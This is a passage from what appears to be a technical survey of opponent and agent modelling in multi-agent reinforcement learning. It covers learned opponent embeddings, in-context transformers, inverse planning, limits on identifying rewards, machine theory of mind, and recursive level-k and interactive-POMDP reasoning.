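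The modelling agent can also act to find out which type it faces. This may be worth a small loss now if the information improves later decisions, but the test can change how the other agent behaves afterwards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting once to test an opponent ends cooperation for good if the opponent never forgives. Some type-based planners account for this by simulating both what an action would reveal and how the other agent would respond.

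### From types to embeddings

Neural networks can learn something like a list of types without anyone writing it. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON), which *BRExIt* (2022) describes as one of the first methods to combine deep reinforcement learning with opponent modelling. One version of DRON has several "expert" networks, each of which estimates the value of every action. A separate opponent network looks at features of the opponent's behaviour and decides how much weight each expert gets. The value of action a in state s is

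Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a),

where the weights add up to 1. This resembles the average in joint action learning, except that the weights apply to learned patterns of play instead of individual opponent actions. DRON doesn't have to predict what the opponent will do, because it can learn the weights from rewards alone.

He and colleagues tested DRON in a soccer game on a 6-by-9 grid. At the start of each game, the scripted opponent chose at random between an offensive and a defensive mode. The researchers designed the opponent network's inputs by hand. These included how often the opponent had made each kind of move and how often the learning agent had lost the ball to it. The table shows average rewards, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

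| Agent | Against the offensive mode | Against the defensive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-network, trained on offensive mode only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Ordinary deep Q-network, trained on defensive mode only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary deep Q-network, trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON with experts, trained on both | 0.870 | 0.486 |

Over the last ten rounds of training, DRON averaged 0.675 and the ordinary network 0.616. DRON did better against the offensive mode but slightly worse against the defensive one. Also training DRON to predict the opponent's actions helped a simpler version of the network but not the version with experts. The agent trained only against the defensive mode lost more often than it won against the offensive mode, an early example of a policy doing badly against an unfamiliar opponent.

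DRON needs hand-designed features and has to see what the opponent does. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) introduced Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), which removes both requirements by learning an embedding that the modelling agent can compute from its own experience.

During training, the other agents follow one of ten fixed policies, and the modelling agent doesn't know which. At each step, an encoder network with a memory reads the modelling agent's latest observation and previous action and produces an embedding, z. A decoder network then uses z to reconstruct what the other agents observed and did at that step. Its error is the squared difference between the reconstructed and actual observations, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual actions. To reduce this error,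 the encoder has to put into z whatever the modelling agent's experience reveals about the others. The modelling agent's policy takes z as an extra input alongside the current observation and learns from rewards.

The decoder uses the other agents' private information only during training, as the correct answers for its predictions. The researchers then discard the decoder. The policy uses only z, which the encoder computes from information available to the modelling agent.

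Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM on three tasks. In a cooperative communication game, each of two agents must reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but can see only the other agent's colour. In a foraging game on a 20-by-20 grid, some food takes two agents to lift, and the modelling agent sees only four cells in each direction. In the third task, the modelling agent is prey and must avoid three predators.

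The experiments compared LIAM with five alternatives. An agent that also saw the others' observations and actions during play gave an approximate upper limit on returns, and an agent with a memory but no separate model gave an approximate lower limit. On all three tasks, LIAM's returns were closer to the upper limit than to the lower one. A classifier that predicted which of the ten policies it faced came close to LIAM in the communication game, where the policies used clearly different messages. It did worse on the other two tasks because it couldn't tell the policies apart. LIAM also earned more than the other two alternatives. One modelled only the agent's own observations and rewards, and the other learned to match the two sides' experiences without reconstructing them.

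One episode of the communication game shows how the embedding changes. The modelling agent's colour was red, which it couldn't see. At the start, the decoder gave all three colours about the same value. By step 7 the decoder favoured blue, and the agent was heading for the blue landmark. The agent kept sending different messages and seeing how its partner reacted. After step 10, the decoder switched to red and the agent changed course. Across episodes, the decoder identified both the agent's colour and the partner's actions more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

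This works only if the other agents' actions affect what the modelling agent observes. Otherwise, the embedding can represent only an average of the possibilities. The main comparison also used the same ten policies for training and evaluation, so it doesn't show how LIAM handles unfamiliar agents.

MeLIBA, published by Zintgraf and colleagues in the same year, also uses an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder produces a probability distribution over embeddings. *Modelling Agents with Variational Autoencoders in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Lenferink, 2022) explains that MeLIBA treats the embedding as the other agent's type. The policy receives the parameters of the distribution, so it can behave differently when the type is still uncertain. The embedding has two levels, one for the other agent's lasting character and one for its current state of mind.

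It isn't clear how much these more elaborate encoders add. In a master's thesis at Delft, Lenferink found that an ordinary classifier with a memory did at least as well as an encoder like MeLIBA's. The results for LIAM suggest that a classifier works when there are only a few policies and they are easy to tell apart. It would help less if the policies overlapped, or if the other agent's current situation mattered more than its identity.

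### Transformers and search

Since 2024, several methods have replaced small recurrent encoders with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer can take a long record of past play as input and adjust its predictions to that record without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-context Learning*, trained a transformer on previously collected games. They show theoretically that the method is equivalent to Bayesian posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one candidate policy according to its current beliefs and responds to it. In theory, the transformer therefore does a form of type-based reasoning, with the training opponents as its list of types.

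*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added planning. Its system, OMIS, starts with ten opponent policies and trains a best response to each. A transformer then learns from games between each policy and its best response to choose the action the best response would take, predict the opponent's action, and estimate future reward. Its input includes extracts from the opponent's recent episodes as well as the current one.

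During play, OMIS simulates several short continuations of the game for each action it could take. It predicts both players' moves and estimates the reward for the position at the end of each continuation. If the best action's estimated value is large enough, OMIS takes that action; otherwise, it follows the policy it learned in training. *BRExIt* had already put learned opponent models inside a tree search, but in OMIS every component adapts to the current opponent.

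OMIS earned higher average returns than DRON, LIAM and MeLIBA in predator-prey, foraging and the cooking game Overcooked. Its search made a large difference, but it used the true rules of the environment. With a learned model instead, OMIS lost some of its advantage but still did better than without search. The researchers didn't test it in games with hidden information, where the search would also have to estimate the state.

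### Agents outside the training set

OMIS was less accurate at predicting the actions of opponents it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 46% in predator-prey, from 63% to 56% in foraging and from 80% to 64% in Overcooked. A fall of about 15 percentage points in two of the three games seems substantial, especially since the unseen opponents came from the same training procedure as the familiar ones, though Jing and colleagues consider the drop small and take it as evidence of good generalisation. OMIS still earned good returns, so it evidently doesn't need very accurate predictions in these games.

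Their theory helps explain the errors. Under its assumptions, OMIS without search treats an unseen opponent as if it were the training opponent with the most similar action probabilities. In the same way, the modelling agent with the two-type list above settled on the coin-flipper when the forager's probability was 0.7. Training on more opponents makes it more likely that one will be close to the unseen opponent.

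Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, generate those opponents automatically. A population of six policies plays against itself, and the strongest replaces the weakest. Each policy also earns a bonus if a classifier can recognise it from its observations and actions, which encourages different styles of play. After 25 rounds there are 150 policies, and the researchers select 30 that span the range of strength. Training on these 30 generally gave better results against unseen opponents than training on hand-written scripts or on opponents from ordinary self-play.

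The same experiments included a simple imitator that copied the best responses without using any information about the opponent. DRON, LIAM and MeLIBA beat it during training but often did worse than it against unseen opponents, which shows that a misleading opponent model can be worse than no model. The researchers' own transformer beat the imitator in both cases. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, whose system combines several prediction targets, found that every method they tested generally performed worse against unfamiliar opponents.

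Some researchers avoid predicting actions explicitly. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) trains a transformer to respond directly to the history of play, and argues that an explicit opponent model may limit generalisation. It acknowledges that the network's ability to adapt depends on how much history it can take in.

A much harder test of this approach gave poor results. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained transformers on data from agents learning to play Overcooked with 80 teammates, all trained by reinforcement learning. They then paired the transformers with teammates that followed hand-written rules. In familiar kitchens, two standard methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and random actions also averaged 7.4. In unfamiliar kitchens, the methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, while random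 actions averaged 8.0. Scores mostly stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same teammate. Longer histories, larger networks and direct access to the teammate's actions didn't solve the problem.

The averages are a little misleading, because one group of teammates could do nearly all the cooking alone. In most familiar kitchens, a random partner scored almost the maximum with them, which left little room for adaptation to help. The two methods failed most clearly in a wide kitchen with the least capable teammates, where they averaged −18 and −23 points while random actions scored 0. Even learning to stop interfering would have raised their scores.

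These results suggest that success with new members of a familiar population is weak evidence of success with agents from a different one. They don't show that transformers can't model unfamiliar partners, since the test covers one game and a severe change from trained to scripted teammates.

### Agents that change during an episode

In nearly all of these experiments, the modelled agent keeps the same policy for a whole episode. It may react to new situations, but it does so by a fixed rule. OMIS faced opponents that switched policies, but only between episodes. In the Overcooked tests, Jing and colleagues kept each teammate's policy fixed for the entire interaction to separate the problem of adapting to a partner from that of two agents adapting to each other.

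The assumption makes it safe to accumulate evidence, because an observation from the first step is as relevant as one from the latest. If the assumption is false, old evidence can delay the agent in recognising a change. Suppose a forager behaves like the left-leaning type for 30 steps, moving left in 27 of them, and then starts choosing at random like the coin-flipping type. By then the odds in favour of the left-leaning type are about 60,000 to 1, and typical coin-flipping behaviour would take about 22 more steps to bring them back to even. Episodes of LIAM's foraging and predator-prey tasks lasted at most 50 steps, so an episode would end before an agent reasoning this way noticed the change.

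An agent can recover faster by giving old observations less weight, or by assuming that the other agent might switch types at any step. If the modelling agent in this example assumes a 1% chance of a switch at each step, it never becomes so certain, and it returns to even odds after about seven steps. However, its predictions are slightly worse when the other agent doesn't change, because it never becomes fully confident in the correct type.

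Allowing for switches handles an agent that moves between known policies, but an agent that is still learning can arrive at a policy that was never on the list or in the training set. According to the OMIS paper, the method may struggle with such opponents, and so may models trained on the paper's automatically generated opponents, each of which stays fixed once generated.

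## How can an agent infer what another agent wants?

The methods in the previous section work best when the modelled agent behaves in ways similar to those the modelling agent has already seen. Knowing the modelled agent's goal also helps to predict what it will do in new situations, for example which detour a forager will take round a new wall.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect reward inference to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People respond to the rules they live under, so a forecast based only on their past decisions can fail when the government changes those rules. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires knowing the rewards that drive it. A reward function is also often much shorter than a policy. In a grid world, the reward function might be just "1 for reaching food", while a policy has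 to specify what to do in every cell.

### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions lead to it. In inverse planning, the modelling agent does this for each goal the other agent might have, then compares the results with what the other agent did.

The comparison depends on how reliably the other agent pursues its goal. If the modelling agent assumed perfect planning, a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Researchers therefore often assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which usually chooses good actions and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Let Q_g(s, a) be the long-run value of action a in state s to an agent with goal g. The agent chooses a with probability

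P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_g(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

The number β describes the agent's reliability. At β = 0, the agent chooses completely at random, and as β grows, its choices approach those of a perfect planner.

Suppose a forager has one piece of food to its left and another to its right, wants only one of them, and can step only left or right. A step towards the food it wants is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0, and it chooses each step with probability proportional to exp(β × value), with β = 1. It then steps left with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, if it wants the left-hand food, and 1/(e + 1), about 0.27, if it wants the right-hand food. Each step left therefore multiplies the odds that it wants the left-hand food by e, about 2.72. If the modelling agent starts with even odds, two steps left raise them to e², about 7.4 to 1, or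 a probability of 0.88.

The predicted probability that the next step is also left is 0.88 × 0.73 + 0.12 × 0.27, or about 0.68. If the map changes, the modelling agent recalculates Q_g and keeps its beliefs about the goal.

The observer's conclusion depends heavily on the β it assumes. The forager in the first section, which stepped towards its goal nine times in ten, has a β of about 2.2 on this scale, so one step was enough to make the observer 90% sure of its goal. An observer that assumes β = 5 would be more than 99% sure after one step, even if that step was a slip.

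Inverse reinforcement learning extends the same idea from goals to whole reward functions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Many reward functions could explain that behaviour, so they looked for one that made the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used Bayesian inference to combine prior knowledge with the observed actions, which gave them a probability distribution over reward functions.

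### The backwards forager

The formula also works when β is negative, but then the agent is most likely to choose its worst action. If β = −1, a forager that wants the right-hand food steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A forager with β = 1 that wants the left-hand food steps left with the same probability.

| Food the forager wants | β | Probability of one step left | Probability of two steps left |
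|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Right | 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Left | −1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Right | −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

If the modelling agent starts by considering all four foragers equally likely, it learns nothing from two steps left about which food the forager wants. The probability of "wants left" stays at 0.5, even after 2,000 steps. If the agent instead gives backwards foragers a prior probability of only 1%, it can become at most 99% sure that the forager wants the left-hand food, however long it watches. The earlier figure of 0.88 depended on both the two steps and the assumption that β = 1.

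The steps fit both foragers equally well. Most people would dismiss the backwards forager as absurd, probably rightly, but they would be relying on what they already believe about agents.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine rewards

A reward function is identifiable if the evidence rules out every alternative, apart from harmless changes such as adding a constant to all rewards. The argument that behaviour alone can't identify it starts with an observer that has unlimited time to watch the agent. The observer could count how often the agent takes each action in each state until it knows the agent's policy exactly, after which it would learn nothing more by watching in the same environment.

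Many reward functions lead to the same policy, even if the agent is perfectly rational. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy". For example, if every outcome earns the same reward, every action is optimal, so a constant reward function fits any behaviour.

An agent that sometimes chooses at random gives away more, because the probabilities of its actions show how much better it considers one than another. Cao and colleagues calculate how much remains unknown. They consider an agent that earns a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes its best policy Boltzmann-rational with β = 1/λ, where λ is the size of the bonus. Let π be its policy, γ its discount factor and T(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

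f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy, with v(s) as the value of each state. On a grid of 20 cells with five actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies only four independent numbers per cell, because the five probabilities add up to 1. That leaves 20 unknowns, one for each cell. What the observer can't separate is immediate reward from future reward. A forager might step left because it likes the next cell or because it wants the food beyond it.

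The observer also has to assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this mapping the agent's planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy.

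Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations like this can't be ruled out by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. One of the simplest combinations has a reward of 0 everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and has a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Both require little more code than the policy itself. Reversing every sign in the true reward function, and having the planner reverse them back before planning, gives a combination that produces the same behavior as the true one and is almost as simple.

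They also argue that a sensible account of a person's wishes and biases would be longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language. But even without the conjecture, behaviour and a general preference for simplicity can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it, because a reversed twin that wants the opposite and acts against its own wants would behave the same way and be about as simple to describe.

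If a modelling agent only wants to predict behaviour, confusing an agent with its reversed twin doesn't hurt its predictions, because the two make the same moves on every map. The confusion matters a great deal if the modelling agent wants to help, because what benefits one harms the other. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that infer human preferences and then act on them. The other degenerate explanations do make predictions worse. A reward for "whatever the forager did in this cell" doesn't help predict what the forager will do when someone moves the wall.

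### Assumptions and extra evidence

The usual solution is to assume that the modelled agent is roughly rational, which rules out the backwards forager. This assumption is easier to justify for a reinforcement learning agent than for a person, since training pushes the agent's policy towards higher rewards.

But assuming rough rationality can still be wrong if the agent's mistakes are systematic. Suppose a forager wants the right-hand food but wrongly believes that a wall blocks the direct path, so it takes five steps left to go around it. An observer that assumes β = 1 treats each step as a separate choice and becomes 99% sure that the forager wants the left-hand food.

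In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse how wrong an assumed planner can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about rewards. They also review attempts to make the assumptions more realistic, for instance by allowing for people's attitudes to risk. In one of these, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model of the planner could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrank as the model improved. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

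Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring what an agent wants requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as nearly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Watching the agent in several environments solves a different part of the problem. If a forager steps left even when a wall separates the next cell from the food, it probably likes that cell for its own sake. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows λ can identify the rewards up to a constant from two sufficiently different environments, if the agent has the same reward function in both. On the 20-cell grid, each environment has 20 unknown state values, and requiring both to give the same 100 rewards produces 100 equations for the 40 unknowns. Seeing the agent act under two different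 discount factors also works. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same approach with several agents that share a reward function but live in different environments.

Observing an agent in more varied environments can't distinguish it from its reversed twin, though, because the two behave identically in every environment. Speech can help. Suppose a forager tells the truth about its goal 90% of the time, whether or not it acts against that goal. If it says it wants the left-hand food and then steps left, it is nine times as likely to want left with β = 1 as to want right with β = −1, assuming the two were equally likely at first.

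The extra information comes from the assumption about honesty. Making a statement is an action, and so is pressing a button to approve of what another agent did. An observer that made no assumptions about how wishes affect speech could therefore attribute any wish to an agent that said "I want the left-hand food." People's reports about themselves are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change the values people report. Still, assuming that people usually mean what they say seems much safer than assuming they never make systematic mistakes.

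### Inferring rewards from several agents

When several agents act together, the best action for each depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two foragers each choose between food on the left and food on the right. To one of them, the left-hand food is worth 1 and the right-hand food is worth r, but either is worth half as much if the foragers collide by choosing the same side. If this forager expects the other to go left with probability 0.8, it gets 0.6 on average by going left and 0.9r by going right. It should go right whenever r is above 2/3, even if it likes the left-hand food better. If it expects the other to go left with probability 0.2, it should go right only if r is above 1.5. An observer that sees it go right can't tell whether it prefers that food or is avoiding a collision.

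It might also be leaving the left-hand food to the other forager out of kindness. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to infer this altruism from behaviour, but says the theory of reward identifiability with several agents "remains limited".

Researchers usually fill in the missing expectations by assuming that the agents are in equilibrium. Each agent then responds to the others' actual policies, which the observer can estimate by watching them. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this may reveal little about the agents' rewards. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, and hunting a hare. If both hunt the stag and the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, it learns only that neither hunter would gain by switching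 to the hare alone. Their payoffs when both hunt hares could still be anything from excellent to terrible. A reward function inferred this way might predict very poorly how a hunter behaves with a partner that prefers hares.

Random choices help here too. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent is Boltzmann-rational given the others' actual policies. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which two hunters have the same payoffs, but one has β = 0.5 and hunts the stag 78% of the time, while the other has β = 1 and hunts it 89% of the time. From these numbers, an observer can calculate that hunting the stag is worth about 3 more than hunting the hare if the partner hunts the stag, and about 1 less if the partner hunts the hare. Even knowing both values of β, the observer can't recover the four payoffs themselves.

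In general, the observer can recover only average rewards. An agent's policy gives one probability for each of its own actions, but its reward may depend on every combination of both agents' actions. If each agent has five actions, there are 25 rewards in every state but only five averages over the other agent's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi find an exception in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the observer can identify the rewards up to a constant if each reward is the sum of two parts, one for each player's action. Even if the foraging game were zero-sum, its rewards couldn't be split this way, because the value of going left depends on whether the other forager also goes left.

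*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when an observer can infer the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game from the players' policies, assuming the players are in quantal response equilibrium. In a one-shot game where the players have m and n actions, their policies provide m + n − 2 linear equations. If the payoffs depend linearly on d unknown numbers, there is a unique solution exactly when d of the equations are independent. With five actions each, there are 25 payoffs but at most eight independent equations, so the observer must already know a formula for the payoffs with no more than eight unknowns.

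*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) goes further by recovering the rewards and β together, under a similar condition. Because doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β, the observer has to fix the scale of the rewards in advance. The method also assumes that β is positive, which is reasonable but rules out the backwards forager instead of solving the problem.

Other recent work accepts that there may be more than one answer. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the full set of payoffs that could explain two players' behaviour, and notes that payoffs of zero everywhere are compatible with any equilibrium. *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for one set of rewards that fits the data, without claiming that it's the true one.

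Real agents are also rarely in exact equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, point out that an established family of methods is very sensitive to noisy or inconsistent data. They instead choose the payoffs that minimise the total amount the players could have gained by changing their own actions. In a simulated market where firms decide how much to produce, their method stayed accurate with noisy data, while the older methods gave degenerate answers.

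Some researchers replace the Nash assumption. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on advertising auctions that assumed only that bidders learn to do about as well, over time, as their best fixed action would have done. Equilibrium also usually requires agents to know one another's goals, and *DIML* (2026) mentions a method that relaxes this requirement by having agents infer those goals. *MA-UITD* treats each agent's beliefs about the others as a separate modelling choice, with equilibrium as one option. This seems the most natural approach for agents that are still learning, since their expectations of one another are often wrong.

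### Self Other-Modeling

In 2018, two research groups published neural networks that inferred goals without solving a new planning problem for each goal. One group's paper, *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), introduced Self Other-Modeling (SOM), in which an agent uses its own policy as its model of another agent. It looks for the goal that would have made it act as the other agent did.

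The policy is a network that takes the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal, and gives a probability for each action. To update the guess, the modelling agent runs the same network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the guess to make the action the other agent actually took more likely, leaving the network's weights unchanged. It typically repeats this ten times per step. The agent then acts on the single most likely goal, so its policy doesn't account for how uncertain the guess is, unlike in Bayesian inverse planning.

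Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three grid games where each agent could see the whole grid but not the other's goal. In the first, two partners each had a secret colour and gathered coins of three colours. They shared a reward for coins of either partner's colour and a penalty for coins of the third. SOM agents collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third, while agents without a goal model collected about equal numbers of each. Two types of agent without a goal model predicted their partner's next action with about 50% accuracy, one of them using a separate network adapted from DRON. Neither gained useful knowledge of the partner's colour from these predictions.

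In the second game, two agents competed for some of the same scarce items, and only one could finish its recipe. SOM won about 75 to 80% of games against agents without a goal model, but lost clearly to an agent that was given its opponent's true goal. In the third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. SOM's advantage was smaller, partly because the agents had to learn both roles before they could use their own policies to model a partner in the other role.

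Across the three games, SOM settled on the correct goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes. When it succeeded in the first two, it usually did so within five steps. These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because there were only a few possible goals and the other agent had usually learned to play the same game in a similar way. SOM cannot represent an agent that has the same goal but pursues it differently. The 2026 heatmap model mentioned in the first section avoids this restriction by learning to predict destinations from other agents' games.

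### ToMnet and the false-belief test

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) introduces ToMnet, a network that learns about other agents purely by observing them. Theory of mind, in psychology, is the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's past episodes in an embedding of its lasting traits. A second part summarises the current episode so far, and a third combines both summaries with the current state to predict what the agent will do. The researchers trained ToMnet on many agents so that it could predict a new agent's behaviour from very little evidence.

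In one experiment, the agents planned optimally on 11-by-11 grids with four objects, and each agent had its own preferences. ToMnet was not given their reward functions, but when the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar embeddings. The researchers then gave 20% of the agents a large penalty for each move. If an agent had previously gone out of its way to reach an object, ToMnet predicted with high confidence that it would seek the same object again. The prediction was less confident if the agent had taken the nearest object, since it might have chosen that object only because it was close. ToMnet had learned to account for both preferences and movement penalties without a built-in model of how agents plan. It learned how rationally to expect agents to act from its training set, in which all the agents planned optimally.

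Another experiment imitated the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. A child watches Sally put an object in one place and leave. Anne then moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to separate what it knows from what Sally knows.

In the grid version, an agent that could see only two cells in each direction passed its favourite object on the way to a marker that it had to visit first. When it reached the marker, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent saw its favourite object move, it became much less likely to turn back towards the old location, but if the swap happened out of sight, its next move didn't change. ToMnet's input included the whole grid, and so every swap, yet it correctly predicted that agents it hadn't trained on would largely ignore swaps they couldn't see. Its error was to predict that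 distant swaps would still have some effect.

ToMnet produced the same pattern even when its training data contained no swaps, so it can't have learned the pattern by watching agents act on outdated information. It may have learned that an agent's next move depends mostly on nearby objects and on where the agent has already been, which would be enough to pass. The test shows that a network can predict the behaviour a false belief causes, but not that it represents the belief separately from the behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the result to watching competent agents with limited sight, not to anything special about ToMnet's design. Later researchers have made the test harder. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), for example, includes questions about what one character thinks another believes. Researchers have also tried similar tests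 on language models.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to predict beliefs directly. They first trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then used these reports as the correct answers. ToMnet learned that agents with narrower vision were more likely to hold false beliefs. But a modelling agent that meets an unfamiliar agent has no such reports to learn from, and it usually can't see the whole environment.

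## What happens when the other agent is modelling back?

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the two sides agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher uses fictitious play, so it counts the mismatcher's past choices and plays the side that has come up more often, or heads if the counts are equal. A mismatcher that knows this rule can keep the same counts, predict the matcher's next choice and play the opposite. It begins with tails, because equal counts make the matcher play heads. Tails is now ahead, so the matcher plays tails, the mismatcher plays heads, and the counts are level again. This cycle repeats, and the matcher loses every round even though its model correctly estimates that the mismatcher shows heads half the time in the long run.

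A better forecast wouldn't help the matcher for long. The matcher might notice that the mismatcher alternates, but if its own rule always picks the same side for a given history, a mismatcher that knows the rule can predict the choice and play the opposite. Tossing a fair coin guarantees the matcher half the rounds on average, though it then can't take advantage of a mismatcher that favours one side. The ordinary learner in Littman's soccer experiment was as helpless against opponents trained to beat it as a matcher with a fixed rule is against a mismatcher that knows the rule.

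### Level-k reasoning

An agent can respond by modelling the other player's model. Economists developed level-k reasoning in the 1990s to explain how people play unfamiliar games. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players of matching pennies always show heads, the higher levels play as follows.

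| Level | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

Level 4 plays the same way as level 0, so the pattern repeats and reasoning at higher levels never leads to a settled answer. A player is sure to win if it is exactly one level above its opponent, but it can lose if it is further ahead. For example, a level-2 matcher loses to a level-0 mismatcher because it plays tails, expecting a level-1 opponent, while the level-0 mismatcher plays heads.

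Every entry in the table also depends on the level-0 habit, and would flip if level-0 players showed tails instead. Designers usually choose this habit by hand, but it can also be learned. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) mentions a framework called BELIEFS that infers level-0 strategies from observed behaviour.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Basic level-k reasoning concerns a single choice with nothing hidden. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi used the interactive POMDP to extend the idea to long interactions under partial observability. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard single-agent problem with hidden state, in which the agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world. In an interactive POMDP, the agent keeps a probability for each combination of a state and a model of the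 other agent, and that model can include the other agent's own beliefs.

Suppose a wall may be hiding some food from forager B. At level 0, forager A has beliefs only about where the food is, and treats B's movements as noise. At level 1, A also has beliefs about what B believes, such as a 0.7 chance that B knows about the food. At level 2, A has beliefs about what B believes about A's beliefs, so it can reason that walking towards the wall would reveal the food to B.

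These beliefs are laborious to update. For each model of the other agent that it considers possible, the modelling agent has to do the following after every step:

1. Solve the other agent's decision problem to find how likely each action was.
2. Work out what the other agent might have observed as a result.
3. Update the other agent's beliefs as that agent would have updated them.
4. Reweight the model by how well it fits the modelling agent's own observations.

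If the other agent is also modelling someone, the first and third steps contain the whole procedure again, one level down. The recursion has to stop somewhere, so in practice the designer picks a maximum level. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems. With ten models and three levels, that is about 1,000 problems, each already hard to solve exactly.

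Cutting off the recursion also causes a problem that more computing power can't fix. A level-2 agent models every other agent as level 1 or below. When two level-2 agents meet, each models the other incorrectly, and neither can correct this because its list of models contains no level-2 agent.

### Rational learning and the grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied agents that do have each other on their lists. The agents play an infinitely repeated game, see every action and know their own payoffs. Each agent uses type-based reasoning to predict the others and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The crucial condition, which Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth", is that each agent's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow. They showed that if this holds, the agents come to predict one another's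 play, and their behaviour eventually gets as close as anyone likes to a Nash equilibrium.

The first half of the result comes from Bayesian updating. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on a Bayesian predictor's total expected error over the whole game. Measured by KL divergence, this total can't exceed log(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the truth. If w is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 6.9. A player whose forecasts were off by 0.1 every round would reach it after 69 rounds, so its errors have to shrink. The bound holds even if the other players are learning.

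The second half follows because a best response to an accurate forecast is nearly a best response to the real policy. Players may still be wrong about what would happen after actions that nobody takes. In a repeated game with known payoffs, these errors matter little because some Nash equilibrium produces the same observed play.

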